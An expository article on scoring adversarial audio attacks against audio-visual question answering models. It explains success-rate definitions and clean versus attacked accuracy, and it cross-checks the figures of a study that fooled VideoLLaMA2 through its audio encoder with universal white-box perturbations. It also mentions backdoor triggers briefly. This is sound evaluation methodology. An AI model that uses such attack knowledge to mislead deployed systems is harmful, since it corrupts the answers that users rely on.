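# Clean and attacked accuracy in audio-visual question answering: telling attack damage from a weak baseline

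## Audio-visual question answering and what it means to attack it

In audio-visual question answering, a model receives the frames and soundtrack of a video, along with a written question about it, and returns a short answer. Researchers score that answer against one that human annotators chose in advance. They built the task to test whether a model can combine evidence from picture and sound. More recently, they have also used it to test how easily someone can make a model answer wrongly by tampering with the input. Measuring the effect of tampering takes some care, because models also give wrong answers on untampered inputs.

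*Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (Li, Wei et al., 2022) gives an example that needs both streams. The question "Which clarinet makes the sound first?" is asked about a video of a musical ensemble. The picture shows where each clarinet is, but some of the instruments on screen are silent, and it is hard to see which clarinet starts first. The soundtrack reveals when a clarinet enters, but a single-channel recording can't show whether it is on the left or the right. A model that matches the first clarinet note to the player who produces it can give the correct answer, "right".

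### The two datasets

Most of the relevant results come from two datasets published in 2022, AVQA and MUSIC-AVQA. The names can be confusing because many papers also use "AVQA" as an abbreviation for the task.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *AVQA* to cover everyday scenes involving animals, vehicles, sports, tools and weather. They drew their clips from VGG-Sound, an existing collection of about 200,000 videos sorted by sound, and ended with 57,015 videos and 57,335 questions. The clips total a little over 158 hours, or about ten seconds each. Thirteen trained annotators wrote the questions and answers by hand, and three annotators other than the writer then checked each question. The questions fall into eight types, including "Which", "Where", "Why" and "Happening". Each question is also labelled "View", "Sound" or "Both", according to the evidence needed to answer it.

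Every question in AVQA has four options, one of them correct, so random guessing should score about 25%. For a question about why the people in a video scream, the options are a roller coaster (the correct answer), a pirate ship, a Ferris wheel and a jumping machine. Yang and colleagues encouraged annotators to write wrong options that would look plausible to someone who had only the picture or only the sound.

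MUSIC-AVQA, the dataset of Li and colleagues, is narrower in subject and more regular in form. It contains 9,288 videos of musical performance, over 150 hours, with 22 kinds of instrument. About a fifth of the videos are synthetic. The researchers combined sounds and images to produce harder scenes than they could find on YouTube. Li and colleagues report 45,867 question-answer pairs, which matches the total of their training, validation and test sets. Some later papers, including *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025), give 45,869, a difference too small to affect any result.

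All the questions come from 33 templates, which annotators completed with the names of instruments, positions and so on. They form three groups:

- Audio questions (16.7% of the total) concern the sound alone, for example whether one instrument is louder than another.
- Visual questions (26.6%) concern the picture alone, for example where the performance takes place.
- Audio-visual questions (56.7%) concern the relation between the two, for example where the first instrument to sound is located.

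The correct answer is always one of 42 short answers: 22 objects, 12 counts, 6 locations, "yes" and "no". The questions do not come with answer options.

MUSIC-AVQA has two revised versions. *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA* (2024) found that for some question types one answer was correct far more often than the others, so a model could score well by learning to give that answer. It introduced MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, which adds videos and questions to even out the answers. MUSIC-AVQA-R rephrases the test questions, bringing their number to 211,572, according to the survey *Music's Multimodal Complexity in AVQA* (You, Diao and colleagues, 2025). It also separates common cases from rare ones. The same model can score differently on the three versions, so accuracy with and without an attack should be compared only within the same version.

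### The models

Two kinds of model now appear in results on these datasets. Specialist models learn this task and little else. Li and colleagues published one with MUSIC-AVQA. It uses ready-made networks to turn each second of sound and picture into lists of numbers, gives more weight to the seconds that seem relevant to the question, and picks one of the 42 answers. It reached 71.5% accuracy on the test set. Work of this kind continues with *CAE-AV* (2026), which keeps large pre-trained networks for sound and vision unchanged and trains only small modules inserted between their layers.

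General-purpose models are built around a language model. In outline, an audio encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of sound, converts the soundtrack into a sequence of vectors, and a visual encoder does the same for the frames. A further layer maps these vectors into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the sound, picture and question as one long sequence and writes an answer. In VideoLLaMA2, a widely used model of this design from 2024, the sequence passes through 28 layers, and information from the sound and picture can mix in each one. A fault in the audio encoder's output can therefore cause a wrong answer even when the picture is intact.

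*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks through sound, uses VideoLLaMA2 as its main model, along with Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, both released in 2025. In its tests without an attack, VideoLLaMA2 scored 95.6% on AVQA and 80.7% on MUSIC-AVQA. In a broader survey focused on music, You and colleagues list 39 methods, from small networks of the 2010s to GPT-4o, and argue that designs built specifically to track events in space and time still have an advantage on questions about music. One of the 39, Qwen2.5-VL, has no audio encoder, so an attack on the soundtrack could not affect it, but that is little evidence of robustness in any useful sense.

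### What an attack is

An adversarial attack, in the sense that matters here, changes the input to a finished model in order to make its output wrong. It leaves the model alone. (Backdoor attacks, by contrast, corrupt the training.) Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be the original input and f(x) the model's output for it. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a small signal to add to x, such that

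f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires the output to change. The second limits the size of the perturbation. Without it, an attacker could meet the definition by replacing the soundtrack with noise. A common limit for sound caps the change to each sample of the waveform. If samples range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, no sample may change by more than 0.01. The limit is meant to keep the altered recording close to the original for a human listener, but it does not guarantee this, and a large limit may allow changes that anyone would hear.

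Wen and colleagues introduce the first condition as meaning that the model makes an incorrect prediction, but the formula only requires a prediction different from the original one. A model that was wrong before the attack can therefore satisfy it by giving another wrong answer, or even the right one. The two requirements are equivalent only when the model's original answer was correct. Assuming that it was is harmless for a very accurate model, but much less so for a poor one.

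Attacks on a video with sound can alter the picture, the sound, or both. Hussain and colleagues change only the sound and leave the video and the question intact. They consider this the more realistic case, since an attacker may control a loudspeaker near a microphone without having access to the camera. When an attack alters only one stream, the model can still use evidence from the other, and for some questions the picture is enough.

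Attacks can also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. In the example of the screaming people, "Ferris wheel" and "pirate ship" would both be successes for an untargeted attack, but "pirate ship" would be a failure for a targeted attack aiming for "Ferris wheel". The two aims therefore need different scoring, and we can infer little about one from the success rate for the other.

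An attacker can also choose between making a new perturbation for each input and making a single one for all of them. A perturbation made for one video can exploit that video's details. A shared perturbation has to work on recordings the attacker may never have heard, so researchers build it from one set of videos and test it on another. Hussain and colleagues use a shared perturbation. For a given size limit, the best set of individual perturbations must do at least as well as the best shared one, because the attacker could use the shared one for every input. A 50% success rate is therefore more notable for a shared perturbation than for individual ones. A shared perturbation is also a more practical threat, since the attacker can prepare it in advance and play it over any recording.

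Attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to the sound would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build a perturbation on one model and try it on another. Researchers can run white-box tests only on models whose parameters they can obtain, which excludes most commercial systems.

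### Accuracy with and without the attack, and accuracy by chance

Suppose a test has N questions. Clean accuracy, C, is the share of them that the model answers correctly when nobody has altered the input. Attacked accuracy, A, is the share of the same N questions that it answers correctly when the attack is present:

C = (correct answers on the original inputs) / N

A = (correct answers on the attacked inputs) / N

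C and A need to be measured on the same questions. If a researcher measures C on the full test set and A on a sample of it, some of the difference between them may come from the choice of sample.

Chance level is the accuracy a model would get on average by guessing. It is 25% in AVQA, where each question has four equally likely options. For MUSIC-AVQA, Li and colleagues put it at 1/42, or about 2.4%. This figure is a little artificial because the wording of a question narrows the possible answers. "How many" calls for a number, and "Is the cello louder" calls for yes or no, which a blind guess gets right half the time. A language model that writes its answer freely can also score below 2.4%, because it may produce words that are not among the 42 possible answers.

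Models can also learn which answers tend to be correct. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the picture and question features with zeros, so that a model could learn only from the pattern of the answers. On the first version of AVQA, the model scored 72.4%, nearly three times chance. They then balanced the dataset by swapping many of the wrong options, which lowered the score to 41.8%. Both teams also trained a model on the question text alone.

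| | AVQA | MUSIC-AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 options per question | 42 for the whole dataset |
| Chance level | 25% | about 2.4% |
| Accuracy from answer patterns alone (Yang and colleagues) | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Accuracy from the question alone (each dataset's own authors) | 48.0% | 54.1% |

Yang and colleagues counted 94 possible answers in MUSIC-AVQA, while Li and colleagues count 42, so the 19.0% from Yang and colleagues may rest on a slightly different set-up. A model with 45% clean accuracy on AVQA is well above chance but less accurate than a model given neither the video's images nor its sound.

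A weak baseline can make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with no attack, and an attacker then adds a perturbation with no effect to every soundtrack. The model still gets the same 40 questions right and the same 60 wrong, so clean and attacked accuracy are both 40%. If the attacker counts every wrong answer as a success, the attack has a 60% success rate even though it changed no answers. A slightly better perturbation that turned ten right answers into wrong ones, and changed nothing else, would raise the count to 70, but it would have caused only ten of those errors.

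Errors that a model makes without any attack can be mistaken for attack damage, and lower clean accuracy means more of them. A model that guessed at random among the 42 answers of MUSIC-AVQA would be wrong about 97.6% of the time, and a table that omitted its clean accuracy would make an attack on it look highly effective. Without an attack, VideoLLaMA2 gets 4.4 of every 100 questions wrong on AVQA and 19.3 on MUSIC-AVQA, based on the clean accuracies that Hussain and colleagues report.

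## Attack success rate and its relation to the two accuracies

Researchers usually sum up the result of an attack in one figure, the attack success rate, but at least four calculations go by that name. Three of them give the same figure for a model that makes no mistakes without an attack. They can differ widely for a model that makes many, because one counts every wrong answer under attack as a success, another ignores questions the model already got wrong, and another counts any change of answer, even a correction. The fourth applies to attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. Wen and colleagues note in their survey that the calculation varies with the setting. It also varies between papers on the same kind of attack, often under the same abbreviation, ASR.

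### What researchers count as a success

The most inclusive calculation of attack success rate counts every wrong answer. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, studied an attack in which someone puts black and white stickers on a road sign so that an image classifier takes it for a different sign. Their untargeted success rate is the probability that the classifier assigns an attacked sign to any class except the true one, which is the error rate under attack, 1 − A. If the classifier misread a sign before the stickers went on and still misreads it afterward, that counts as a success. Zhao and Stamm define accuracy on unattacked signs as a separate measure, so a reader can compare the two.

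Other researchers start from the items that the model gets right and ask what share of them the attack turns wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested 192 image classifiers to find out whether larger images are easier to attack. They restricted the success rate to correctly classified images in order to separate the effect of the attack from errors that the classifier makes anyway. For a question-answering model, the same calculation is

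S = (questions right without the attack and wrong with it) / (questions right without the attack).

Unless stated otherwise, "attack success rate" and S refer to this quantity below. The useless perturbation from the earlier example, which left 40 of 100 answers right, has an S of zero rather than 60%. The drawback is a smaller denominator. Only the 40 questions answered correctly before the attack count, so each lost answer raises S by 2.5 percentage points.

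A looser standard counts any change of answer as a success, whether the original answer was right or wrong. It comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a classifier on most images. They measured the "fooling ratio", the proportion of images whose labels change when the perturbation is added, on the 50,000 validation images of ILSVRC 2012, a standard image-recognition test. This measure does not use the true label, so a corrected mistake also counts as fooling. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise requires the label to change for at least a chosen share of the images.

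Later papers have kept the name but changed the calculation. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on systems that recognise vehicles in radar images. They credit "fooling rate" to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treat "attack success rate" as another name for it, and say it was originally called "error rate". But their formula divides the lost answers by the initially correct ones, which gives S, not the fooling ratio of 2016 or the error rate under attack.

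The size of the discrepancy depends on clean accuracy. Let F be the share of all questions on which the answer changes, and r the share of initially wrong questions on which it changes. Then

F = C·S + (1 − C)·r.

The fooling ratio is therefore a weighted average of the attack's effect on right answers and its effect on wrong ones, and it can't differ from S by more than 1 − C. The main classifier that Lemeire and colleagues attacked had a test accuracy of 99.6%, so the two quantities differ by at most 0.4 points and the change of definition hardly matters. For a model with 60% clean accuracy, the gap could reach 40 points.

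Lemeire and colleagues also calculate the rate separately for each class of vehicle and then average the results. This gives every class the same weight, however many correct answers it started with. Suppose a model answers 90 audio-visual questions and 10 audio questions correctly, and an attack makes it get 45 of the first group and 9 of the second wrong. The success rates are 50% and 90%, which average 70%. Pooling the questions gives 54 out of 100, or 54%. Either figure is defensible, but combining S with C and A requires the pooled one.

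The usual measure of a targeted attack is the share of answers that match the attacker's choice. Zhao and Stamm define it as the probability that the classifier assigns an attacked sign to the attacker's chosen class. If the attacker's choice is wrong for every item, the targeted rate can't exceed the error rate under attack, because every match is also an error. The targeted rate has no such fixed relation to S, because some matches may fall on questions the model was already getting wrong. The model may even have given the attacker's answer before the attack, so the clean target rate matters as a control.

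Wen and colleagues' survey shows how easily the two aims get mixed. Its text defines the success rate of an adversarial attack as the proportion of incorrect predictions after the perturbation, but the formula directly below counts the outputs that equal a target answer. A wrong answer other than the target therefore counts as a success only under the text's definition.

"Clean accuracy" has a different meaning in backdoor research. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the model gives a preset answer whenever a trigger, such as a particular background noise, is present. A good backdoor must leave the model working normally the rest of the time, and Wen and colleagues list this "lossless performance" among the requirements of such an attack. Clean accuracy in a backdoor paper is therefore the accuracy of a corrupted model on ordinary inputs, whereas in work on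 adversarial perturbations it is the accuracy of a model that the attacker has not altered. A high clean accuracy in a backdoor paper is thus partly the attacker's achievement.

Some of these differences go back to what researchers mean by an adversarial example in the first place. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions from earlier theoretical work:

- In a "prediction change", the model's answer to the altered input differs from its answer to the original.
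- In the "error region" definition, the model's answer is wrong for the altered input.
- In a "corrupted instance", the model's answer to the altered input is wrong for the original input.

They argue that the three nearly coincide in practice if the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. Either condition can fail for questions about video and sound, because accuracy can be modest and an audible perturbation may change the correct answer. For example, if the added sound contains a recognisable violin, "yes" becomes a reasonable answer to "Is a violin playing?", even though the labelled answer is still "no".

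### The four outcomes for a single question

All these measures become easier to compare once the results with and without the attack are side by side, question by question. Each question has one of four outcomes. The model can be right both times or wrong both times. It can go from right to wrong, which makes a lost answer, or from wrong to right, which makes a gained one. Here is an invented run of 100 questions:

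| | Right with the attack | Wrong with the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the attack | 30 (right both times) | 30 (lost) | 60 |
| Wrong without the attack | 10 (gained) | 30 (wrong both times) | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Papers normally print the totals at the edges of the table, which here are a clean accuracy of 60% (first row) and an attacked accuracy of 40% (first column). The four numbers inside the table contain more information than these totals, and most of the confusion over success rates comes from trying to recover the four numbers from the totals.

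Let L be the lost answers and G the gained answers, each as a share of all questions. S is the lost answers divided by the initially correct ones, or L/C, so

L = C·S.

In the example, 0.60 × 0.50 gives 0.30, the 30 lost answers. The accuracy drop follows from the fact that the questions right both times contribute equally to C and A. They cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

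C − A = L − G.

The drop is therefore a net figure. In the example it is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and it would also be 20 points if the attack had made 20 correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct. An attack that changes many answers in both directions can produce the same drop as one that only makes a few correct answers wrong.

The gained answers can also be recovered when a paper reports S along with both accuracies. Under attack, the correct answers consist of those that survived, C(1 − S), and those that the model gained. Subtracting the survivors gives

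G = A − C(1 − S).

For the run above, this is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10. Because of rounding, the result is accurate to within about 0.15 percentage points if all three figures are given to one decimal place, as in 60.0%, and about 1.5 points if they are whole percentages.

The error rate under attack splits in a similar way. It consists of the lost answers and the questions wrong both times:

1 − A = C·S + (1 − C − G).

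The first part is damage that appeared with the attack. The second part is questions the model already got wrong, whether or not the attack changed the wrong answer. In the example, each part is 30 points.

### One run, several published figures

The same 100 questions can thus support several headline figures, all of them calculated correctly.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | 60 wrong / 100 | 60% |
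| Attack success rate (S) | 30 lost / 60 initially right | 50% |
| Relative drop in accuracy | (60 − 40) / 60 | 33% |
| Accuracy drop | 60 − 40 | 20 points |
| Any change of answer | 40 to 70 changed / 100 | 40% to 70% |

The last row is a range because the four outcomes don't show whether a wrong answer stayed the same. The 30 lost and 10 gained answers certainly changed, but anywhere from none to all of the 30 answers that were wrong both times may also have changed, from one wrong answer to another. If every question called for "yes" or "no", each would have only one wrong answer, and the figure would be exactly 40%. A targeted rate could be anything up to 60%, depending on which wrong answers the model gave.

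A researcher would choose the first row to make the attack look strong, or the accuracy drop to make the model look robust. The same spread can also appear without dishonesty, because different subfields tend to report different measures. A figure of 60% in one paper and 33% in another may therefore describe two attacks with identical effect.

Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, report the relative drop. The models they tested answer a series of questions about an image by ranking 100 candidate answers, and the attacks replace words in the question with near-synonyms. The model that sees the image but not the earlier conversation ranked the correct answer first 46.6% of the time before the stronger of two attacks and 36.1% after it. Yu and Rieser give both accuracies along with the relative drop of 22.5% (10.5 / 46.6). Without the accuracies, readers might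 take 22.5% for the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong, which is true only if the attack made no wrong answers correct.

### Gained answers

An untargeted attack can correct a mistake because it pushes the model away from its present answer, and when that answer is wrong, the next one may be right. With four options, as in AVQA, a model that switches from a wrong answer to a random one of the other three will be right a third of the time. If this happened on all 40 initially wrong questions in the example, the model would gain about 13 correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Accidental corrections should be rarer when the model chooses freely among the 42 answers of MUSIC-AVQA.

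Some attacks produce gains more systematically. For example, a model might face 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. Without an attack, it gets 30 of each half right, so its clean accuracy is 60%. An attacker then plays a sound that makes the model answer "yes" every time. The model loses the 30 questions it had correctly answered "no" and gains the 20 it had wrongly answered "no", so its attacked accuracy is 50%. The attacker controls every answer, yet accuracy falls by only 10 points. S is 50%, and the relative drop is about 17%.

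Gained answers also decide whether a common shortcut is valid. Many readers, and some papers, calculate the attack success rate from the two accuracies alone, as 1 − A/C. This expression is the relative drop under another name, since (C − A)/C is the same thing. Putting C − A = L − G into the definition of S gives

S = 1 − A/C + G/C.

The shortcut equals S when G is zero and is too low by G/C otherwise. In the run of 100 questions, it gives 33% instead of 50%. The 17-point error is the 10 gained answers divided by the 60 initially correct ones. For a given number of gained answers, the error grows as clean accuracy falls.

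Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, state the shortcut as an equation, which is correct in their set-up. They attacked language models by rewording questions or putting misleading text in front of them, using 300 randomly chosen questions from each dataset. Their attacked accuracy is the number of questions the model answered correctly both with and without the attack, divided by the size of the full test set. This excludes questions that went from wrong to right, so G is zero by definition and the equation holds. On the invented run, they would report an attacked accuracy of 30%, and 1 − 30/60 gives the correct 50%. The equation would give the wrong rate if a reader applied it to a paper that reported the ordinary attacked accuracy of 40%.

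Readers can also use the identities to check printed results. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 77.82% to 42.36% when questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were reworded. The printed success rate of 45.57% agrees with the equation. When misleading text was added to questions from another mathematics dataset, the same model's accuracy fell from 89.16% to 20.01%. The equation gives a success rate of 77.6%, but the printed rate is 38.32%. Gained answers can't explain the difference, because solving for G gives about −35 points and G can't be negative. At least one of the three figures must therefore be wrong or refer to something else.

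The same results contain a second discrepancy, and its cause is easier to see. Under the misleading-text attack, the five models' attacked accuracies on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, match those on GSM8K to the second decimal, although the clean accuracies and success rates for the two datasets differ. The most likely explanation is a column copied into the wrong place. The implied gains for CommonsenseQA are positive, about 16 points for GPT-3.5, so the figures would look possible to anyone who didn't know that Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes gained answers.

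### Leaving out the questions a model gets wrong

Researchers can also prevent gained answers by attacking only the examples the model already answers correctly. The two papers that best illustrate this do it in different ways.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues filter separately for each classifier. They measure clean accuracy on the full test set, attack only the images that the classifier labels correctly, and divide the number it still labels correctly by the size of the full set. Images it mislabels before the attack still count as wrong afterwards, so A = C(1 − S), an equation they also give. They report clean accuracy, so a reader can calculate any of the three figures from the other two.

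This exact relation is useful in their experiments, which fix the success rate at 90% and compare classifiers by how large the perturbation must be to reach it, rather than by success rate at a fixed perturbation size. Under their definition, every classifier's attacked accuracy is then a tenth of its clean accuracy, so one that starts at 95% ends at 9.5% and one that starts at 60% ends at 6%. The remaining gap in attacked accuracy reflects only the difference in clean accuracy, and the perturbation size is the measure of robustness.

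In *VQAttack*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied five models that answer questions about still images, building each attack on one model and then trying it on the others. They report selecting 6,000 questions from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA, two standard collections, and keeping only questions that every target model answered correctly. Their success rate is the share of attacked questions for which the model's reply is not among the correct answers.

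As written, that definition is the error rate under attack, which Zhao and Stamm also use. The filter makes it equal to S because clean accuracy on the selected questions is 100% for every model, so there are no earlier errors to count and no wrong answers for the attack to correct. With C = 1, the error rate under attack, the attack success rate, the relative drop and the accuracy drop all equal 1 − A. Yin and colleagues report rates between 13% and 61% on VQAv2 for attacks built on one model and tried on another with a different design, and each rate is the share of correct answers lost.

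These rates are slightly conservative because of how answers are scored. Each VQAv2 question comes with answers from ten people, who don't always agree, so several answers may be acceptable. To pass the filter, a model had to give the most common answer, but an attack counted as a success only if the model's new answer was outside the whole set of correct answers. An attack that shifts a model from the most common answer to a less common but acceptable one is therefore not counted as a success.

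The denominator of a success rate may differ from the sample size given in the description of the experiment. All of Yin and colleagues' printed rates for VQAv2 are multiples of 0.02%, which is the pattern that 5,000 questions would produce. With 6,000 questions, some of these rates couldn't occur. One printed rate is 30.36%, for example, but 1,821 successes out of 6,000 would give 30.35% and 1,822 would give 30.37%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the meaning of the rates.

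Filtering has its own drawback, since the results don't cover the questions that researchers removed. An attack can have a 50% success rate on a filtered test whether the model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly or only 30%. Questions that five models all get right are also likely to be easier than average, which affects comparisons between models.

"Attacked accuracy" therefore has several meanings too. Applied to the invented run, the approaches described above give three different values:

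| How researchers treat initially wrong questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and score them like the rest | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Leave them unattacked and count them as wrong | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Remove them from the test | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When the filter is specific to one model, S is the same in every row because it does not depend on the questions the model answered incorrectly before the attack. Attacked accuracy ranges from 30% to 50%. The shortcut 1 − A/C gives the correct success rate in the second and third rows but not in the first.

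### What the two accuracies allow when S is missing

Many papers report clean and attacked accuracy on the full test set but don't state how many correct answers the attack turned wrong. A reader then can't calculate S exactly, but can use the two accuracies to find the range it must lie in.

The unknown is L, the share of lost answers. Every lost answer was right without the attack, so L can't be larger than C. Every lost answer is also wrong with the attack, so L can't be larger than 1 − A. In the other direction, L can't be negative. It must also be at least C − A, because lost answers have to account for the whole drop in accuracy and for any gains that partly hid it. Dividing these limits by C gives

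max(0, (C − A)/C) ≤ S ≤ min(1, (1 − A)/C).

The attack success rate is at least the relative drop in accuracy, or zero if accuracy rose under attack. It is at most the error rate under attack divided by clean accuracy, capped at 100%.

If clean accuracy is 60% and attacked accuracy is 40%, the attack success rate can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Suppose the test has 100 questions. At the lower end, the attack turns 20 of the 60 correct answers wrong and corrects none of the 40 mistakes. At the upper end, it turns all 60 correct answers wrong and corrects all 40 mistakes. The second case is far-fetched outside a yes-or-no test, but it is consistent with both accuracies.

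The range narrows quickly as the model improves. In the following cases the attack always halves accuracy, so the lower limit is always 50%:

| Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Most answers the model can gain | Range for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5% | 5 points | 50% to 55.3% |
| 80% | 40% | 20 points | 50% to 75% |
| 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% to 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% to 100% |

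A model can gain answers only on questions it first got wrong, and gained answers can't outnumber the correct answers under attack, so G is at most 1 − C and at most A. The range of possible values for S is therefore at most (1 − C)/C wide. At 95% clean accuracy, this limit is a little over 5 points, so the two accuracies almost determine S. At 60%, it is 67 points, and the two accuracies narrow S down very little unless attacked accuracy is very low.

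When attacked accuracy is close to zero, S is well determined even for a poor model. If accuracy falls from 40% to 2%, at least 95% of the initially correct answers must have become wrong, whatever happened to the other answers. Unchanged accuracy, however, is good evidence of a harmless attack only when clean accuracy is high. If clean accuracy is 95%, an attack that leaves accuracy unchanged can have turned at most 5.3% of the correct answers wrong. If it is 50%, the attack may have made every correct answer wrong and every wrong answer correct.

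A reported fooling ratio can narrow the range further. Lost and gained answers together can't exceed F, the share of questions on which the answer changed, and the difference between them is C − A. Adding the two relations gives

S ≤ (F + C − A) / (2C).

With a clean accuracy of 60% and an attacked accuracy of 40%, a fooling ratio of 70% lowers the upper limit for S from 100% to 75%, and a fooling ratio of 40% lowers it to 50%. For yes-or-no questions the expression gives S exactly, because every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

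These limits assume that C and A come from the same questions, scored the same way, and that A includes gained answers. If researchers measured attacked accuracy on a different sample, the true S may lie outside the range. If they attacked only the initially correct questions, the range is wider than necessary because 1 − A/C gives S exactly. VideoLLaMA2's clean accuracy is 95.6% on AVQA and 80.7% on MUSIC-AVQA, so the range can be at most 4.6 and 23.9 points wide, respectively.

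## The SoundBreak study: testing a 96% success rate

Hussain and colleagues report clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and attack success rate for seven attacks on two datasets. Readers can check these figures against each other, because the two accuracies limit what the success rate can be. Their headline result is a 96% success rate, which they argue reflects damage by the attack rather than a weak baseline. The accuracies support that argument. But for five of the fourteen combinations of attack and dataset, the three figures can't all describe the same test.

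### Set-up

For each attack in their preprint of 20 January 2026, Hussain and colleagues add a single ten-second sound to the soundtrack of every test video. The sound repeats in longer videos, so it plays once in an AVQA clip, which lasts about ten seconds, and about six times in the average MUSIC-AVQA video, which lasts almost a minute. The attacks are untargeted, and the researchers prepared them with white-box access to VideoLLaMA2.

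The seven attacks target different parts of the model's processing. Three target attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences each step of the computation.

| Attack | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | Make the correct answer less likely |
| Audio encoder | Change the encoder's representation of the sound |
| Vision attention | Reduce the weight on the picture |
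| Audio attention | Increase the weight on the altered sound |
| Random attention | Scramble the weights |
| Hidden states | Change the representations in all 28 layers |
| Combined | All six effects at once |

Hussain and colleagues prepared all seven sounds using AVQA videos and report testing them on 2,000 questions from AVQA and 2,000 from MUSIC-AVQA. The AVQA questions test how well a sound works on new videos of the kind it was made for, while the MUSIC-AVQA questions test how well it works on musical performances, which sound quite different.

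Their success rate is S, which, as they point out in an appendix, keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from inflating the figure.

### Results for the seven attacks

| Attack | AVQA: S | AVQA: clean accuracy | AVQA: attacked accuracy | MUSIC-AVQA: S | MUSIC-AVQA: clean accuracy | MUSIC-AVQA: attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 96.03% | 95.6% | 3.9% | 13.80% | 80.7% | 75.0% |
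| Audio encoder | 89.12% | 95.6% | 11.0% | 12.92% | 80.7% | 74.7% |
| Audio attention | 56.21% | 95.6% | 41.0% | 9.81% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Vision attention | 18.72% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 7.94% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 9.81% | 80.7% | 75.8% |
| Hidden states | 15.13% | 95.6% | 79.5% | 10.28% | 80.7% | 76.6% |
| Answer probability | 10.27% | 95.6% | 85.0% | 10.74% | 80.7% | 74.3% |

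On AVQA, the combined attack leaves the model with almost no correct answers. Attacking the audio encoder alone does nearly as much damage, and Hussain and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main weak point. The same two sounds have little effect on MUSIC-AVQA, where no attack lowers accuracy by more than 6.4 points.

The paper gives the combined attack's accuracy drop on AVQA as 91.8 points, although the printed accuracies differ by 91.7. Rounding can explain the discrepancy. If the model answered 1,912 of the 2,000 questions correctly without the attack and 77 with it, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.85%, a drop of 91.75 points. Rounded to one decimal place, the attacked accuracy is 3.9% and the drop is 91.8 points.

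### The claim about the baseline

Hussain and colleagues argue that high success rates come from distortions caused by the attack rather than from a weak baseline, and they cite the clean accuracies as evidence. In the appendix, they describe the 91.8-point degradation as "attributable entirely to the adversarial perturbation".

SoundBreak's use of S already deals with the simplest form of the objection. The success rate could still mislead if many of the initially correct answers were lucky guesses, because such answers are easily lost. But the model's clean accuracy of 95.6% leaves little room for lucky guesses.

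Most of the errors under attack are also new, meaning that the model had answered those questions correctly before. Under the combined attack, it gets 96.1% of AVQA questions wrong, up from 4.4%, so at least 91.7 of those 96.1 percentage points are new errors. For the encoder attack, at least 84.6 of 89 points are new. A weak baseline therefore can't explain either result, even if the attacks are judged by error rate instead of S.

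On MUSIC-AVQA the choice of measure matters more. The model gets 25% of questions wrong under the combined attack, but S and the two accuracies imply that only 11.1 points of this are lost answers. The model also got the other 13.9 points wrong without the attack, so reporting 25% as the success rate would mostly count errors the attack didn't cause. Hussain and colleagues avoid this by using S.

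The comparison shows that the added sound made the difference, but it does not justify the word "entirely". A sound of the same size that was not optimised against the model might have done some of the same damage, and testing this requires a control perturbation.

### Checking the AVQA figures against one another

On AVQA, the clean accuracy C and attacked accuracy A determine the success rate S to within 4.6 points. As the previous section showed, S must be at least (C − A)/C and at most (1 − A)/C. Hussain and colleagues do not run this check, so the ranges below apply these limits to their reported accuracies.

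| Attack | Printed S | Range the accuracies allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 96.03% | 95.9% to 100% | fits |
| Audio encoder | 89.12% | 88.5% to 93.1% | fits |
| Audio attention | 56.21% | 57.1% to 61.7% | 0.9 points too low |
| Answer probability | 10.27% | 11.1% to 15.7% | 0.8 points too low |
| Hidden states | 15.13% | 16.8% to 21.4% | 1.7 points too low |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 4.8% to 9.4% | 7.8 points too high |
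| Vision attention | 18.72% | 3.8% to 8.4% | 10.4 points too high |

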